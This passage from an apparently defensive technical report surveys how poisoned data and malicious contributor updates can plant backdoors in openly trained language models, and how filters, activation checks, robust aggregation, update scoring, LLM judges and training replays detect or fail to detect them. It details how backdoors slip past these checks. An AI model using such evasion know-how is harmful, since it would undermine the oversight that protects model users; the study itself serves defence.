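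An outsider in an open network would find this attack harder to use. In the main experiments, the attacker supplied all the training examples. When Draganov and colleagues mixed in clean data, success depended on the share of poisoned examples, not their number, which is the opposite of what Souly and colleagues found for their backdoors. A contributor who supplies one example in a thousand would presumably achieve little, but the risk is much greater for an organiser who accepts a complete fine-tuning dataset from one stranger.

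Having a language model rewrite documents removes some kinds of poison. Graf and colleagues found that this removed gibberish and repeated instructions but kept about two-thirds of planted claims. A faithful rewrite has to preserve a document's claims, so rewriting works best against poison that a sensible writer wouldn't produce.

### Finding 250 documents among 260 million

Even a very accurate filter has trouble with something this rare. Suppose that a collection has D documents, of which P are poisoned, and that a filter catches a share r of the poison and wrongly flags a share f of the clean documents. The share of flagged documents that are really poisoned is

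$$\frac{rP}{rP + f(D-P)}$$

The largest experiment by Souly and colleagues used 260 billion tokens, or about 260 million documents at 1,000 tokens each. If 250 of those documents are poisoned, a filter that catches every one and wrongly flags only 0.1% of clean documents will also flag about 260,000 clean ones, so fewer than 0.1% of the flagged documents will be poisoned.

Reading all 260,000 false alarms would take people about 13,000 hours at the speed assumed earlier, which would cost $195,000 at $15 an hour. Training a model with 13 billion weights on this text would cost about $45,000, by the same method that gave $1.05 million for Covenant-72B, so reviewing the alarms would cost more than four times as much as the training. A second filter with the same false-alarm rate would reduce the false alarms to 260, but only if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. Two filters that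 are both triggered by unusual writing, however, will tend to flag the same pages.

However, an organiser can delete every flagged document without reviewing any of them, and lose only 0.1% of the text. False alarms then do little harm, and the main danger is the poison that the filter misses. If it misses a share 1 − r of the poison, an attacker who wants 250 documents to get through has to place 250/(1 − r). The table combines this with the 0.13% inclusion rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for comments, assuming that the extra filter comes after the ones they tested.

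| Poison that the filter catches | Poisoned documents needed for 250 to get through | Web pages an attacker would have to target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | About 190,000 |
| 50% | 500 | About 385,000 |
| 90% | 2,500 | About 1.9 million |
| 98.4% | About 15,600 | About 12 million |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | About 190 million |

The 98.4% comes from *TraceGuard* (2026), which describes a filter for data that combine images and text. Across 19 poisoned collections, the filter caught that share of the poison on average, and never less than 90%, while wrongly removing 5.4% of the clean examples. The best rival filter caught 46.9% of the poison and removed 23.0% of the clean examples. If *TraceGuard*'s averages held for 260 million text documents, such a filter would remove 246 of the 250 poisoned ones and about 14 million clean ones. Many organisers could accept that loss, and the four remaining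 poisoned documents should be too few for a backdoor. However, the averages may not carry over to plain text, which lacks the link between picture and caption that such a filter can examine.

The table is also based on the assumption that a filter misses documents at random. An attacker who can run the same filter will submit only documents that pass it, so the filter may catch almost none of them. Graf and colleagues assume that attackers can do this with publicly released filters. An organiser could keep one filter secret until the data are fixed, but then outsiders couldn't check it beforehand.

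### Looking for outliers inside a model

Some poisoned documents look normal to a reader but have something in common that shows up in a model's activations. To search for them, an auditor runs every document through a model and records a list of numbers for each, taken from one of the layers. One method groups the lists and inspects any small group that stands apart. Another, known as spectral signatures, finds the direction in which the lists vary most and gives document i the score

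$$s_i = \big(v \cdot (h_i - \mu)\big)^2$$

Here hᵢ is the list for that document, μ is the average list and v is the direction of greatest variation. The auditor removes the documents with the highest scores. This works if the poison causes much of the variation, which depends heavily on how common the poison is.

Let a share ε of the documents be poisoned, and suppose that their average differs from that of the clean documents by a distance δ along some direction. If the documents in each group vary by σ² along it, the total variance there is

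$$\sigma^2 + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\delta^2$$

Poison that makes up 2% of a fine-tuning dataset doubles the variance only if δ is about seven times σ. For 250 poisoned documents among 260 million, δ has to be about 1,000 times σ. Ordinary differences between documents, such as those between recipes and computer code, will hide anything smaller.

Auditors can improve their chances of finding poison by first sorting the documents by topic. If the 250 poisoned documents are all about teapots and the collection has 10,000 pages about teapots, the poison makes up 2.5% of that group. Poison that covers many topics, like that of Hu and colleagues, would stay rare in every group.

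Detection has worked poorly in tests, even where poison is common. The attack by Draganov and colleagues survived activation clustering, spectral signatures and two related methods. But the numbers these methods analysed came from a separate, general-purpose model that had never learned the planted behaviour. An auditor who used the poisoned model might see a clearer difference between poisoned and clean examples, but would have to train that model first.

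### From a behaviour back to its documents

Influence methods start from a behaviour that somebody has already noticed. Suppose that a user reports the cooking assistant's verse about the sea. The auditor wants to know which training documents made that reply more likely. Retraining the model once without each document would answer this for documents taken singly, but with 260 million documents it would take 260 million training runs. Influence functions estimate the answer from gradients:

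$$I(z, q) = -\nabla L(q)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

L(q) is the model's loss on the suspicious reply, and L(z) is its loss on a training document z. The matrix H describes how the gradient of the training loss changes as the weights change. The result estimates how the loss on the reply would change if the document counted slightly more in training. A large negative value means the document made the reply more likely.

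The auditor needs the weights, the training data and an example of the behaviour. Computing a gradient for every document takes about as much compute as the original training run. For Covenant-72B, a single gradient at two bytes per weight fills about 145 gigabytes, and H has far too many entries to compute exactly. Researchers therefore approximate H, compress the gradients and score only a shortlist of documents.

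An auditor who knows the trigger can first search the text for "blue teapot", which takes much less computation than influence methods. Those methods are more useful when the trigger is unknown or the documents are worded differently from the reply. Even then, the scores can be misleading. Each of 250 similar documents may have a small influence because the model would learn nearly the same thing from the other 249. The scores also approximate the effect of small changes near the final weights, but the poison may have acted early in training. An auditor can test the result by removing the suspected documents and retraining, which doubles the training bill.

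Poison of the kind that Draganov and colleagues studied would be hard to trace in this way, because its effect comes from thousands of examples that don't mention the subject. More broadly, Casper and colleagues point to recent work suggesting that models can infer general knowledge from scattered pieces of information in their training data. If nobody has noticed strange behaviour, the auditor has nothing to trace and must rely on other checks, including scanners that need only the finished model.

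### Outvoting the poison

Unlike these checks, which are meant to find the poisoned documents, a certified partition defence leaves them in the data and limits their effect. The organiser uses a hash of each document to assign it to one of k separate slices, then trains one model on each slice. All k models then vote on the answer to each question.

The guarantee follows from counting. Each document goes into exactly one slice, so adding a poisoned document can change at most one model and therefore at most one vote. Suppose that the winning answer has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂. Each vote that moves from the first to the second narrows the gap by two, so p poisoned documents can't change the winner as long as

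$$2p < n_1 - n_2$$

Suppose 25 models vote on whether an email is spam, with 19 votes for spam and 6 against. If an attacker adds six poisoned documents and each one turns a vote, the result is still 13 to 12 for spam. A seventh could reverse it. The guarantee holds whatever the documents contain, and the organiser doesn't need to know which ones are poisoned. If the attacker can also alter existing documents, each alteration can turn two votes, because the old version may disappear from one slice and the new version may land in another.

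This method is much less practical for a large language model. Protection against 250 added documents requires a gap of more than 500 votes, so the organiser needs at least 501 models, and with exactly 501, all of them have to agree. Training them need not take more computing in total, since each is trained on only 1/501 of the data. But for Covenant-72B that share is 2.2 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per weight, the rule of thumb that Souly and colleagues followed, this suits a model with about 110 million weights, more than 600 times smaller than Covenant-72B. If each model kept all 72 billion weights, most of them would be wasted on so little text, and every answer would require running 501 large models.

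Voting also works less well for open-ended writing, because many replies are equally good. The models can vote on one token at a time, but they will often split between several reasonable words, and the winning word's lead may be too small to guarantee anything. If all the models start from the same pretrained model, the guarantee doesn't cover a backdoor in its weights, which could control every vote at once.

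The method suits narrow decisions with a few possible answers, such as classifying email. If the organiser puts everything from one contributor into the same slice, that contributor can change only one vote, however many poisoned documents they submit. In an open network, this limit holds only if the same person can't join under many names.

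## Checking contributors' updates during training

A contributor who receives clean text can still submit an update unrelated to it. Covenant-72B's organisers couldn't repeat everyone's training in the roughly 70 seconds between rounds of computation, so they needed quicker ways to decide which updates to accept. Such checks either compare the updates with one another or measure each one's effect on the model.

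### Comparing contributors with one another

Plain averaging of contributors' updates offers no protection against poisoning. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that a single contributor can make the average take any value, however many honest contributors there are. In computer science, "Byzantine" participants are those who may send anything, through malice or a fault.

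Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits the influence of outliers. Suppose that n contributors each propose a change to every weight, and that contributor i proposes the value xₖⁱ for weight k. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each weight separately:

$$g_k = \operatorname{median}(x_k^1, \dots, x_k^n)$$

The trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest share β of the values for each weight and averages the rest, the set Uₖ:

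$$g_k = \frac{1}{(1-2\beta)\,n} \sum_{x \in U_k} x$$

Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, compares whole updates. If up to f contributors may be malicious, it gives each update Vᵢ a score based on its distance from the n − f − 2 updates nearest to it, the set N(i), and selects the update with the lowest score:

$$\text{score}(i) = \sum_{j \in N(i)} \lVert V_i - V_j \rVert^2$$

Krum scores each update using only the updates nearest to it. If the score included every update, one attacker could shift the group's centre with a distant update and get an accomplice's update near the new centre selected. The proof that Krum works requires 2f + 2 < n, where n is the number of contributors and f is the number who are malicious, so the smallest group it covers with one malicious member has five contributors.

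Here is such a group, training a model with only two weights:

| Contributor | Change to first weight | Change to second weight | Krum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.10 |
| B | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.8 | 2.1 | 0.15 |
| D | 1.1 | 2.2 | 0.15 |
| E (malicious) | 10.0 | −10.0 | about 442 |

The four honest updates average 1.025 for the first weight and 2.025 for the second. Including E's update changes the averages to 2.82 and −0.38, so the second weight moves in the wrong direction. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all stay close to the honest average. The median gives 1.1 and 2.0. The trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest value for each weight, gives 1.1 and 1.97. Krum selects A's update, 1.0 and 2.0.

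These comparisons need very little computation. An average round of Covenant-72B had about 24 submitted updates, which make 276 pairs. Measuring the distance for every pair would take about 1/85,000 of the computation used to produce one update, although the machine doing the comparison would have to download every update.

Krum's larger drawback is wasted work. With 17 updates in a round, it would use one and discard the other 16. A variant called MultiKrum averages several of the best-scoring updates, and practitioners often prefer it because it performs better. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gave the first proof that MultiKrum is also robust, with guarantees that are never worse than Krum's.

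All these rules assume an honest majority. In an open network that means a majority of identities, which a Sybil attack can overturn. The rules also assume that honest contributors train on similar data. Blanchard and colleagues treat honest updates as independent random draws from the same distribution. That is a reasonable approximation for Covenant-72B, where the organisers handed out portions of one large collection. But if one contributor trained on Welsh text and everyone else on English, the rules might discard the Welsh update as an outlier, even though it was the only one that taught the model any Welsh.

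Compression causes another problem for the median. Covenant-72B's contributors sent only 64 of every 4,096 values, so most of the proposals for any one weight were zero. If 17 contributors had independently chosen which values to send, the median would have changed, on average, less than one of the model's 72.7 billion weights. In practice their choices overlap, because they all send their largest values, but the median would probably still erase most of the training. A rule that compares whole updates, such as Krum, doesn't have this problem.

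### The room that honest differences leave

Suppose E submits 1.8 for the second weight instead of −10. The trimmed mean is still 1.97, so E loses no influence, and E now looks just like B, who honestly submitted 1.8. A rule based only on these numbers can't accept B and reject E.

A shift from 2.025 to 1.97 is small, but it adds up if it goes in the same direction every round. Honest differences partly cancel out. Let σ be the usual spread of honest values for one weight, and suppose that one of n contributors always deviates by σ in the same direction. After T rounds of plain averaging, the accumulated shift and the typical accumulated noise are about

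$$\text{shift} = \frac{T\sigma}{n}, \qquad \text{noise} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{T}{n}}$$

With 17 contributors, the shift and the noise are equal after 17 rounds. After 1,700 rounds, the shift is ten times as large as the noise. This calculation ignores that later training pushes a weight back if the shift makes predictions worse. That correction should work well against crude damage, but ordinary training has little to correct in a backdoor that doesn't activate on ordinary text.

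A better rule can't remove this problem entirely. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, showed that for a simple class of learning problems, the error of any method is at least of the order of

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{s}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{sn}}$$

where α is the malicious share of contributors and s is the number of examples each contributor has. The second term comes from ordinary randomness and shrinks as more people join, but the first doesn't. With one malicious contributor among 17, α is about 0.06, while 1/√n is 0.24. With 100 among 1,700, α is still 0.06, but 1/√n has fallen to 0.02. In the larger network, the malicious contributors therefore matter more than chance does. Language models fall outside the simple class that this bound covers, but it would be surprising if they were easier to protect.

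The guarantees also weaken as models grow, because small errors in each weight add up. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) compares the coordinate-wise rules with the best available methods. If the only assumption is a limit on how much honest updates vary in any direction, the worst-case error of the median and the trimmed mean is larger by a factor of √d, where d is the number of weights. For Covenant-72B, √d is about 270,000. A guarantee that weak is of little use to an auditor, even though real attacks may cause far less error than the worst case.

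Krum's proof also requires honest updates to be close to the true gradient. With five contributors, one of them an attacker, the typical distance between an honest update and the true gradient must be less than 24% of the gradient's length. With 17 contributors, seven of them attackers, which is the most Krum allows, the limit is about 3%. Larger batches of text reduce the distance, but single gradients in language-model training are often noisy, so an organiser would need to measure whether a run meets the condition.

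For this reason, Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues combine a comparison rule with another check in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*. They limit how far any contributor can pull the average, to handle large disturbances, and recalculate the gradients of randomly chosen contributors, to handle a series of small ones. Their method protected training from seven kinds of attack on an image model and four on a language model. Earlier methods did not withstand all of these attacks.

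### How long a planted update lasts

If later training erases a backdoor within a few rounds, an attacker has to keep rejoining the training and runs a greater risk of being caught. Most of the evidence on how long backdoors last comes from federated learning. *Neurotoxin* (2022) compares an ordinary backdoor attack with one designed to last. In one experiment, the attacker took part in every other round while the attack was under way. The ordinary backdoor had a lifespan of 11 on the study's measure, and the durable one had a lifespan of 51. The durable backdoor lasted several times longer, but it still faded in this experiment.

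In the same study, the ordinary attack needed at least 40 consecutive periods of participation to work every time. If an attacker on an open network had to tamper with 40 updates, replaying a random 3% of the run would have about a 70% chance of including at least one of them. But the 40 comes from an older experimental setting, and the number may be quite different for a large language model.

Newer results on language models are mixed. Ersoy and colleagues' pipeline backdoor largely survived clean safety training, while Souly and colleagues' language-switching backdoors mostly faded under training that contradicted them. Neither group measured what happens to a backdoor that a contributor plants in a few rounds of a long pretraining run, so an auditor shouldn't count on such a backdoor disappearing.

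An attacker may also not need the backdoor to last, because tampering with the final rounds leaves it little time to fade. Those rounds therefore warrant more checking than a uniform random sample would give them. Replaying all of Covenant-72B's final phase would cost about 1.3% as much as the whole training run. A backdoor planted in that phase would have had to survive only the organisers' own fine-tuning to reach the chat version.

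### Watching the signals in a pipeline

*SENTINEL* describes a method for checking activations in pipeline training that compares each machine's signals with the recent history of its stage. Comparing machines' activations with each other doesn't work, because machines in the same stage process different text, so their activations differ even when everyone is honest, and machines in different stages hold different layers.

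The organiser places trusted machines, called verifiers, between the stages. Each verifier keeps a running average of the activations that pass through it:

$$m_t = 0.9\,m_{t-1} + 0.1\,\bar{h}_t$$

Here h̄ₜ is the average of the activations from one stage at step t, and mₜ is the updated running average. The verifier keeps a similar average for the gradients passed backward. It then measures in four ways how far each machine's signal is from the running average, including the typical size of the difference and the share of numbers with the opposite sign. If any distance falls outside its recent normal range, the verifier flags the machine. It bans a machine after five violations, or immediately if the deviation is extreme. A machine that behaves normally for 100 steps has one violation removed, which protects honest contributors from being banned over a few unlucky batches.

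When the researchers compared signals with the current average alone, only 23% of the machines they flagged were malicious, and training went badly wrong. When they used the running average, which includes the history, the method made no mistakes in that test.

Corrupted activations from an early stage distort everything that later machines compute from them, so honest machines can appear malicious. When a verifier flags a machine, it therefore notifies the verifiers for later stages, which stop counting deviations for that batch.

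The main experiments trained a model with 0.6 billion weights on 128 machines. In most tests, 25% of the machines in each stage were malicious, but tests that mixed attacks used 37.5%. In the mixed tests, across three text collections, the verifiers caught 87–92% of the malicious machines, and 82–92% of the machines they flagged were malicious. The F1 score, which combines these two rates, was between 86.7% and 89.5%.

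The largest model had four billion weights and was trained on 176 machines. The verifiers caught only 68.6% of its attackers, although 94.9% of the machines they flagged were attackers. The F1 score was 79.6%, lower than the figures in the paper's introduction (over 90%) and conclusion (over 85%). The attacked model still had a loss of 3.71, close to the 3.67 of a model trained without attacks.

The method requires considerable trust. The organiser has to run the verifiers and the first and last stages, and only honest machines may take part in the warm-up period, which lasted 1,000 of the 5,000 steps in the main experiments. Fewer than half of the machines in every stage may be malicious. The researchers ensured this by fixing the number of malicious machines in each stage. If a quarter of 128 machines were malicious and the organiser assigned all 128 at random to 16 stages of eight, there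 would be roughly an 80% chance that at least one stage had no honest majority. Larger stages would reduce that risk.

The verifiers are cheap because they need no graphics chips. The paper estimates that a verifier costs 15 cents an hour and a training machine $1.21. At those prices, 32 verifiers for 128 training machines would add about 3% to the bill. Assigning every piece of work to two machines, as Lu, Dai and colleagues proposed, would catch every deviation but halve the speed of training.

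All these experiments tested disruption of training, not hidden backdoors. The distinction matters because *SENTINEL*'s argument relies partly on the finding that the attacks it misses do little harm. For example, when attackers reversed the sign of the gradients they passed back, the verifiers caught none of them, but the loss rose only from 3.82 to 3.89. The paper also proves a limit on how far undetected tampering can move the model from a good solution.

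That is reassuring for an organiser who wants the training to succeed, but much less so for an auditor looking for a backdoor. The attack by Ersoy and colleagues hardly changed the loss, and it came from the position that *SENTINEL* monitors. *SENTINEL* lists backdoors as a remaining threat. Its verifiers might notice a backdoor if planting it required unusual signals, but the tests don't show this, because the attackers in them were trying to ruin the model.

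### Scoring an update by its effect

The scoring system that selected Covenant-72B's updates is called Gauntlet. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, after using it to train a smaller model with 1.2 billion weights. A machine called the validator applies a contributor's update to a copy of the model and measures the loss on a small batch of text, D, before and after:

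$$\text{score}(\Delta) = L(\theta, D) - L(\theta - \eta\Delta, D)$$

The factor η makes the step smaller than the one used in training, because the effect of a single update is noisy. A positive score means the update improved the model's predictions. The scores vary too much between rounds to compare directly, so the validator uses them only to rank the contributors it has just tested. A rating system designed for multiplayer games then combines the rankings over time.

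The validator can't tell from this score alone whether a contributor copied someone else's good update, so it measures the improvement both on the text it assigned to the contributor and on other text. Honest training should help more with the assigned text, because the model has just seen it. If a contributor copied an update or never used the assigned text, the difference should be about zero on average. In Covenant-72B, a contributor whose update helped more with the other text received a negative score.

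The validator also checks a larger group of contributors in ways that take less compute. It confirms that each update arrived on time and in the right format, and that the contributor's copy of the model matches its own. In the smaller run, each failure cut the part of the score that depends on assigned text by a quarter, so five failures in a row would leave less than a quarter of it.

To save computation, the validator tests only a sample of the updates. In the smaller run, the validators could evaluate five contributors per round, while the average included updates from the 15 contributors with the best scores. At least ten of those 15 updates therefore entered the model without anyone measuring their effect in that round. They were included because of their contributors' earlier records, but a contributor with a good record can still submit a bad update. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge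 this risk in the 2025 paper, along with the possibility that the scores don't reveal malicious behaviour at all.

Testing more updates would take relatively little computation. If each of the two batches had 100,000 tokens, measuring the loss before and after applying an update would take about 1.1% as much computation as producing a Covenant-72B update. This assumes that the validator is honest and has a copy of the model loaded. The organiser also has to trust the validator, because whoever runs it decides which contributions count.

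Normalisation limits the harm from a single update. In the smaller run, the organisers scaled every update to the same length. For Covenant-72B, Lidin and colleagues scaled updates relative to their median length, so that nobody could dominate the average by sending enormous numbers. But normalisation has no effect on an update's direction.

An update can pass all these checks and still carry a backdoor. Suppose that it consists of an honest part h and a malicious addition d. For a small step, its score on ordinary text is approximately

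$$\eta\,(g \cdot h + g \cdot d)$$

where g is the gradient of the loss on that text. The honest part makes the first term positive. The second term is close to zero if the addition barely affects ordinary predictions, as is the case with a backdoor that stays inactive without its trigger. The contributor has also really trained on the assigned text, so the comparison with other text looks normal too.

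Testing on more text helps only if the text contains the trigger. Suppose "blue teapot" affects one token in a million, and the backdoor raises the loss on that token by 10, a very large increase. The average loss then rises by 0.00001. A batch of 100,000 tokens would contain an affected token only about one time in ten, and a validator who saw a small rise in loss would have no reason to suspect a backdoor.

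Good performance on ordinary tasks is weak evidence that a model is safe. *Ghost in the Cloud* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single malicious participant in shared training achieved an 80% attack success rate, with a detection rate of only 7%, without making the model worse at ordinary tasks.

The Covenant-72B report includes no backdoor tests of the base model or the chat version, and no experiments with deliberately poisoned updates. Its evaluations cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following. The results show that enough contributors did useful work to produce a capable model, but they provide little evidence about whether any contributor also added a backdoor.

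### Checking answers for reinforcement learning

Answers submitted for reinforcement learning are easier to inspect than updates because they are text, but the usual scoring program checks only the format and final result. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) examines what happens when contributors submit correct answers that also contain something unwanted.

In the training method they examined, the model gets several answers to each question, and each answer receives credit according to how its reward rᵢ compares with the rest of the group:

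$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If six of 12 answers are correct, each correct one gets a credit of +1 and each wrong one gets −1. The credit applies to every token in the answer, so a correct answer with an irrelevant slogan in the middle trains the model to produce both the solution and the slogan.

Blagoev and colleagues trained small models, with 1.5 billion weights, on mathematics and programming tasks. One of every four participants was malicious. They then tested two defences, with these results:

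| Behaviour the attacker wanted | Result without a defence | Token-probability check | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A set phrase in the answer | Nearly 100% of answers within 40 training steps | Stopped | Stopped |
| Code that loads an attacker's library | Over 50% of answers | Stopped | Stopped |
| False arithmetic, such as 2 + 2 = 5 | About 90% success | Not stopped | Worked until about step 50, then faded |
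| Needlessly long answers | Length more than doubled | Not stopped | Not stopped |

The token-probability check works when everyone uses the same model. The checker runs a submitted answer through its own copy and confirms that every token was among the 50 most likely at that point. This takes about as many operations as writing the answer, but it is much faster because the checker can process all the tokens at once instead of producing them one by one. The check rejects text that the model would hardly ever write, but it accepts "5" after "2 + 2 =", because a small model might make that mistake. It also accepts the long answers, because the attacker generated them with the model itself.

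TOPLOC, a method Ong and colleagues published in 2025, addresses the related problem of checking whether a contributor ran the declared model or a substitute that needs less compute. INTELLECT-2, the run that collected answers from outside machines, used it. While the model writes an answer, the contributor's software records a compact fingerprint of the largest activations in the model's final layer. The checker runs the finished text through its own copy of the model and compares the activations with the fingerprint, allowing for small numerical differences between chips.

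A matching fingerprint is good evidence that the declared model processed the text, but not that the model wrote it. A contributor could in principle write an answer by hand, run it through the correct model and obtain a valid fingerprint. The organiser therefore also needs to check how likely the declared model was to produce those tokens. The false arithmetic and the long answers would probably pass both checks, since they can consist entirely of tokens the declared model might produce.

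A language-model judge examines the content instead. Blagoev and colleagues used a model with 14 billion weights and cancelled the reward for any answer it labelled malicious. In a separate test, the judge reasoned in writing before deciding. It accepted 1.5% of the answers with false arithmetic and 3.8% of those with the set phrase, but it also rejected about a quarter of the honest, high-quality answers. Without written reasoning, it accepted 95% of the honest answers but also 86% of those with the phrase. A larger judge with 32 billion weights was better at recognising honest answers but accepted 37% of those with the phrase, often because it didn't mention the phrase in its reasoning.

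The larger the model in training, the less computation the judge adds relative to training. A judge with 14 billion weights uses about three times as much computation to read an answer as a model with 1.5 billion weights uses to train on it. For a model as large as Covenant-72B, reading the answer would take about 6% as much computation as training on it, plus the computation for the judge's written reasoning. Blagoev and colleagues argue that the same judge would be good enough for answers from a model of any size, but they tested it only in training small models.

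The way the organiser distributes questions also affects how well attacks work. The false-arithmetic attack worked almost as well with a much smaller share of malicious participants when participants chose their own questions. A very small malicious share wasn't enough to teach the model the set phrase when everyone answered the same questions. Giving each question to several contributors is therefore an easy precaution. Withholding the correct answers from contributors didn't help, because attackers could usually work them out. Limiting answer length is the most direct defence against needlessly long answers, but the limit has to leave enough room for difficult questions.

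None of these attackers tried to get around the defences. Blagoev and colleagues note that someone might add text that causes the judge to approve a malicious answer, so the success rates in the table are probably too favourable to the defender. They suggest a stricter check for networks in which everyone has the same model. If the random choices used to generate an answer are public, another participant can generate it again and reject the original if the two differ. If the organiser assigns those choices beforehand, contributors also can't produce many answers and submit the one that suits them. The check requires different machines to produce exactly the same result from the same calculation, which ordinary training software doesn't guarantee.

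## Re-running parts of the training

An auditor with some trusted machines can repeat part of a contributor's training and compare the results. This can expose a harmful addition that scoring misses, because the addition still changes the weights. The main difficulty is that, even without tampering, two machines often get slightly different results from the same calculation.

### Fixing the record before drawing the sample

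Su and colleagues designed their system, OVIG, for a client who pays one provider to fine-tune a model. An audit goes like this:

1. The client publishes fingerprints of the starting weights and the data, together with the order of the data, the random seeds, the optimiser settings and the number of steps.
2. The provider trains the model and saves its state at regular intervals, for example every 2,000 steps.
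3. The provider publishes fingerprints of the saved states and the finished model.
4. A public random number, which nobody could have known before the provider published the fingerprints, determines which intervals the auditors will replay.
5. For each of these intervals, the provider hands over the saved states at the start and end. The auditors check them against the fingerprints, repeat the training from the start state and compare their result with the end state.
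6. If every replayed interval passes, the provider gets paid. If a majority of the auditors reject any of them, the provider loses the payment and some or all of the deposit.

The sample has to be chosen after the provider publishes the fingerprints. A provider who knew the sample before training could work honestly in the sampled intervals and cheat in the rest. A provider who learned it after training but before publishing the fingerprints could redo the sampled intervals and alter the record to fit. The random number also has to come from an outside source. If the sample depended only on the fingerprints, the provider could keep making small changes to the record until it produced a convenient sample.

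The saved states form a chain, with each interval starting from the state where the previous one ended. The first state has to match the declared starting weights, and the last has to match the model the client receives. Without these links, a provider could keep a record of honest training and deliver a different model.

The client also has to fix the order of the data in advance, because the order can do harm even when every document is clean. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) mentions earlier research in which attackers planted a backdoor just by reordering the training examples. If a contributor chose such an order and declared it, a replay in the same order would match, and the check would miss the backdoor. In an open network, the organiser should therefore set the order or derive it from public randomness.

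### Why honest machines disagree

Computers store most numbers only approximately and round after every addition, so the result can depend on the order in which they add. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* gives the example of adding 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 in 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits:

| Order of addition | After two numbers | After three numbers |
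|---|---|---|
| 0.1, then −0.1, then 0.2 | 0 | 0.200000003 |
| 0.1, then 0.2, then −0.1 | 0.300000012 | 0.200000018 |

In the top row, 0.1 and −0.1 cancel exactly, and the only error left comes from storing 0.2 in binary. In the bottom row, the computer has to round the sum of 0.1 and 0.2, and subtracting 0.1 doesn't remove that rounding error.

Later rounding can make such a difference much larger. The same paper gives the example of adding 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2 in two different orders. In 32-bit arithmetic, the totals differ by about two millionths, but they are so close to the halfway point between two 16-bit numbers that rounding to 16 bits gives 23.390625 for one and 23.375 for the other.

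Training a model requires a huge number of such sums, because every entry in a matrix product is a sum of many products. A GPU divides each sum among its processing units and combines the partial results. Different types of GPU have different numbers of units and amounts of fast memory, so they divide the work differently and add in different orders. The researchers found that training on three types of Nvidia GPU produced different models, even with the same software, random seed and settings for repeatable results. The models diverged further as training went on. Repeated runs on the same type of GPU gave identical results.

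An auditor could therefore use the same type of chip as the contributor, but this limits who can audit. Matching the chip type may not be enough when a contributor spreads the work over several chips, as in Covenant-72B, because the results then also depend on how the chips combine their partial sums.

### Forcing identical arithmetic

If every machine adds in the same order, an auditor can require an exact match. *Verde*, mostly by researchers at Gensyn, describes a software library called RepOps that does this. Each entry in the product of two matrices A and B is a sum:

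$$C_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} A_{ik} B_{kj}$$

The GPU can calculate different entries at the same time and in any order, because they don't affect each other. Within an entry, RepOps makes it add the products one after another, from k = 1 to K. This leaves some of the GPU's capacity unused. The table shows how much longer training took than with ordinary software:

| Model | GPU | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
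| DistilBERT, 66 million weights | T4, 16 GB | 258% |
| DistilBERT, 66 million weights | A100, 40 GB | 312% |
| Llama, one billion weights | T4, 16 GB | 374% |
| Llama, one billion weights | A100, 40 GB | 67% |
| Llama, eight billion weights, fine-tuned in part | A100, 80 GB | 126% |

The slowdown applies to the whole run, even if the auditor replays only a small part of it. If Covenant-72B's contributors had needed 67% more time, the accepted work would have cost about $1.75 million instead of $1.05 million. When the paper appeared in early 2025, RepOps supported only 32-bit arithmetic and one GPU per machine. Training often uses 16-bit numbers to save time and memory, so the full cost of switching to RepOps would probably be higher.

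A model trained on trusted machines doesn't need reproducible arithmetic, so the overhead also reduces what an open network can save. With extra time h, the earlier condition for saving money, r + q × m < 1, becomes

$$(1+h)(r + q\,m) < 1$$

When h is 0.67, the contributors' price plus the cost of the audit (r + q × m) has to stay below about 60% of the trusted price. If contributors charge half the trusted price, one auditor can replay at most about 10% of the run.

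Exact arithmetic makes it possible to settle a dispute with very little computation. In *Verde*, a client gives the same job to at least two trainers, and a referee steps in if their results differ. Suppose that each trainer saved 20 states at equal intervals. The referee compares the fingerprints and finds the interval in which they first disagree. Both trainers then repeat that twentieth of the run, saving 20 states within it, and continue in this way until they reach a single training step. The repeated work adds up to

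$$\frac{1}{20} + \frac{1}{20^2} + \frac{1}{20^3} + \cdots = \frac{1}{19}$$

or about 5% of the run for each trainer. With 100 saved states it would be about 1%, but for a model with eight billion weights the storage would rise from a few hundred gigabytes to a few terabytes.

The trainers send the referee a fingerprint of every operation in the disputed step, such as one matrix multiplication. The referee finds the first operation on which they disagree. If they disagree about its inputs, the fingerprints show who is wrong. If they agree on the inputs but not on the output, the referee repeats that one operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

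The referee is certain to accept the right result if at least one trainer is honest. But if all the trainers cheat in the same way, their results agree and there is no dispute. In an open network, one person could control all the trainers under different names. The method also requires at least two trainers to do the whole job, which at least doubles the computing bill before any dispute. The method seems more useful for an organiser who has only part of the run repeated.

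*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* describes another way to get an exact match. The trainer calculates with 64-bit numbers and rounds the result of each layer to 32 bits, which usually removes the differences between chips. But when a result is almost halfway between two 32-bit numbers, one chip may round it up and another down. The trainer therefore logs the rounding directions, and the auditor follows the log in these close cases.

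This gave exact replays across three types of GPU, for an image model with 23 million weights and for GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The log for GPT-2 took about 20 megabytes per training step, although the auditor needed only about 20 of its entries. The trainer has to record every entry because nobody can tell beforehand which ones the auditor will need.

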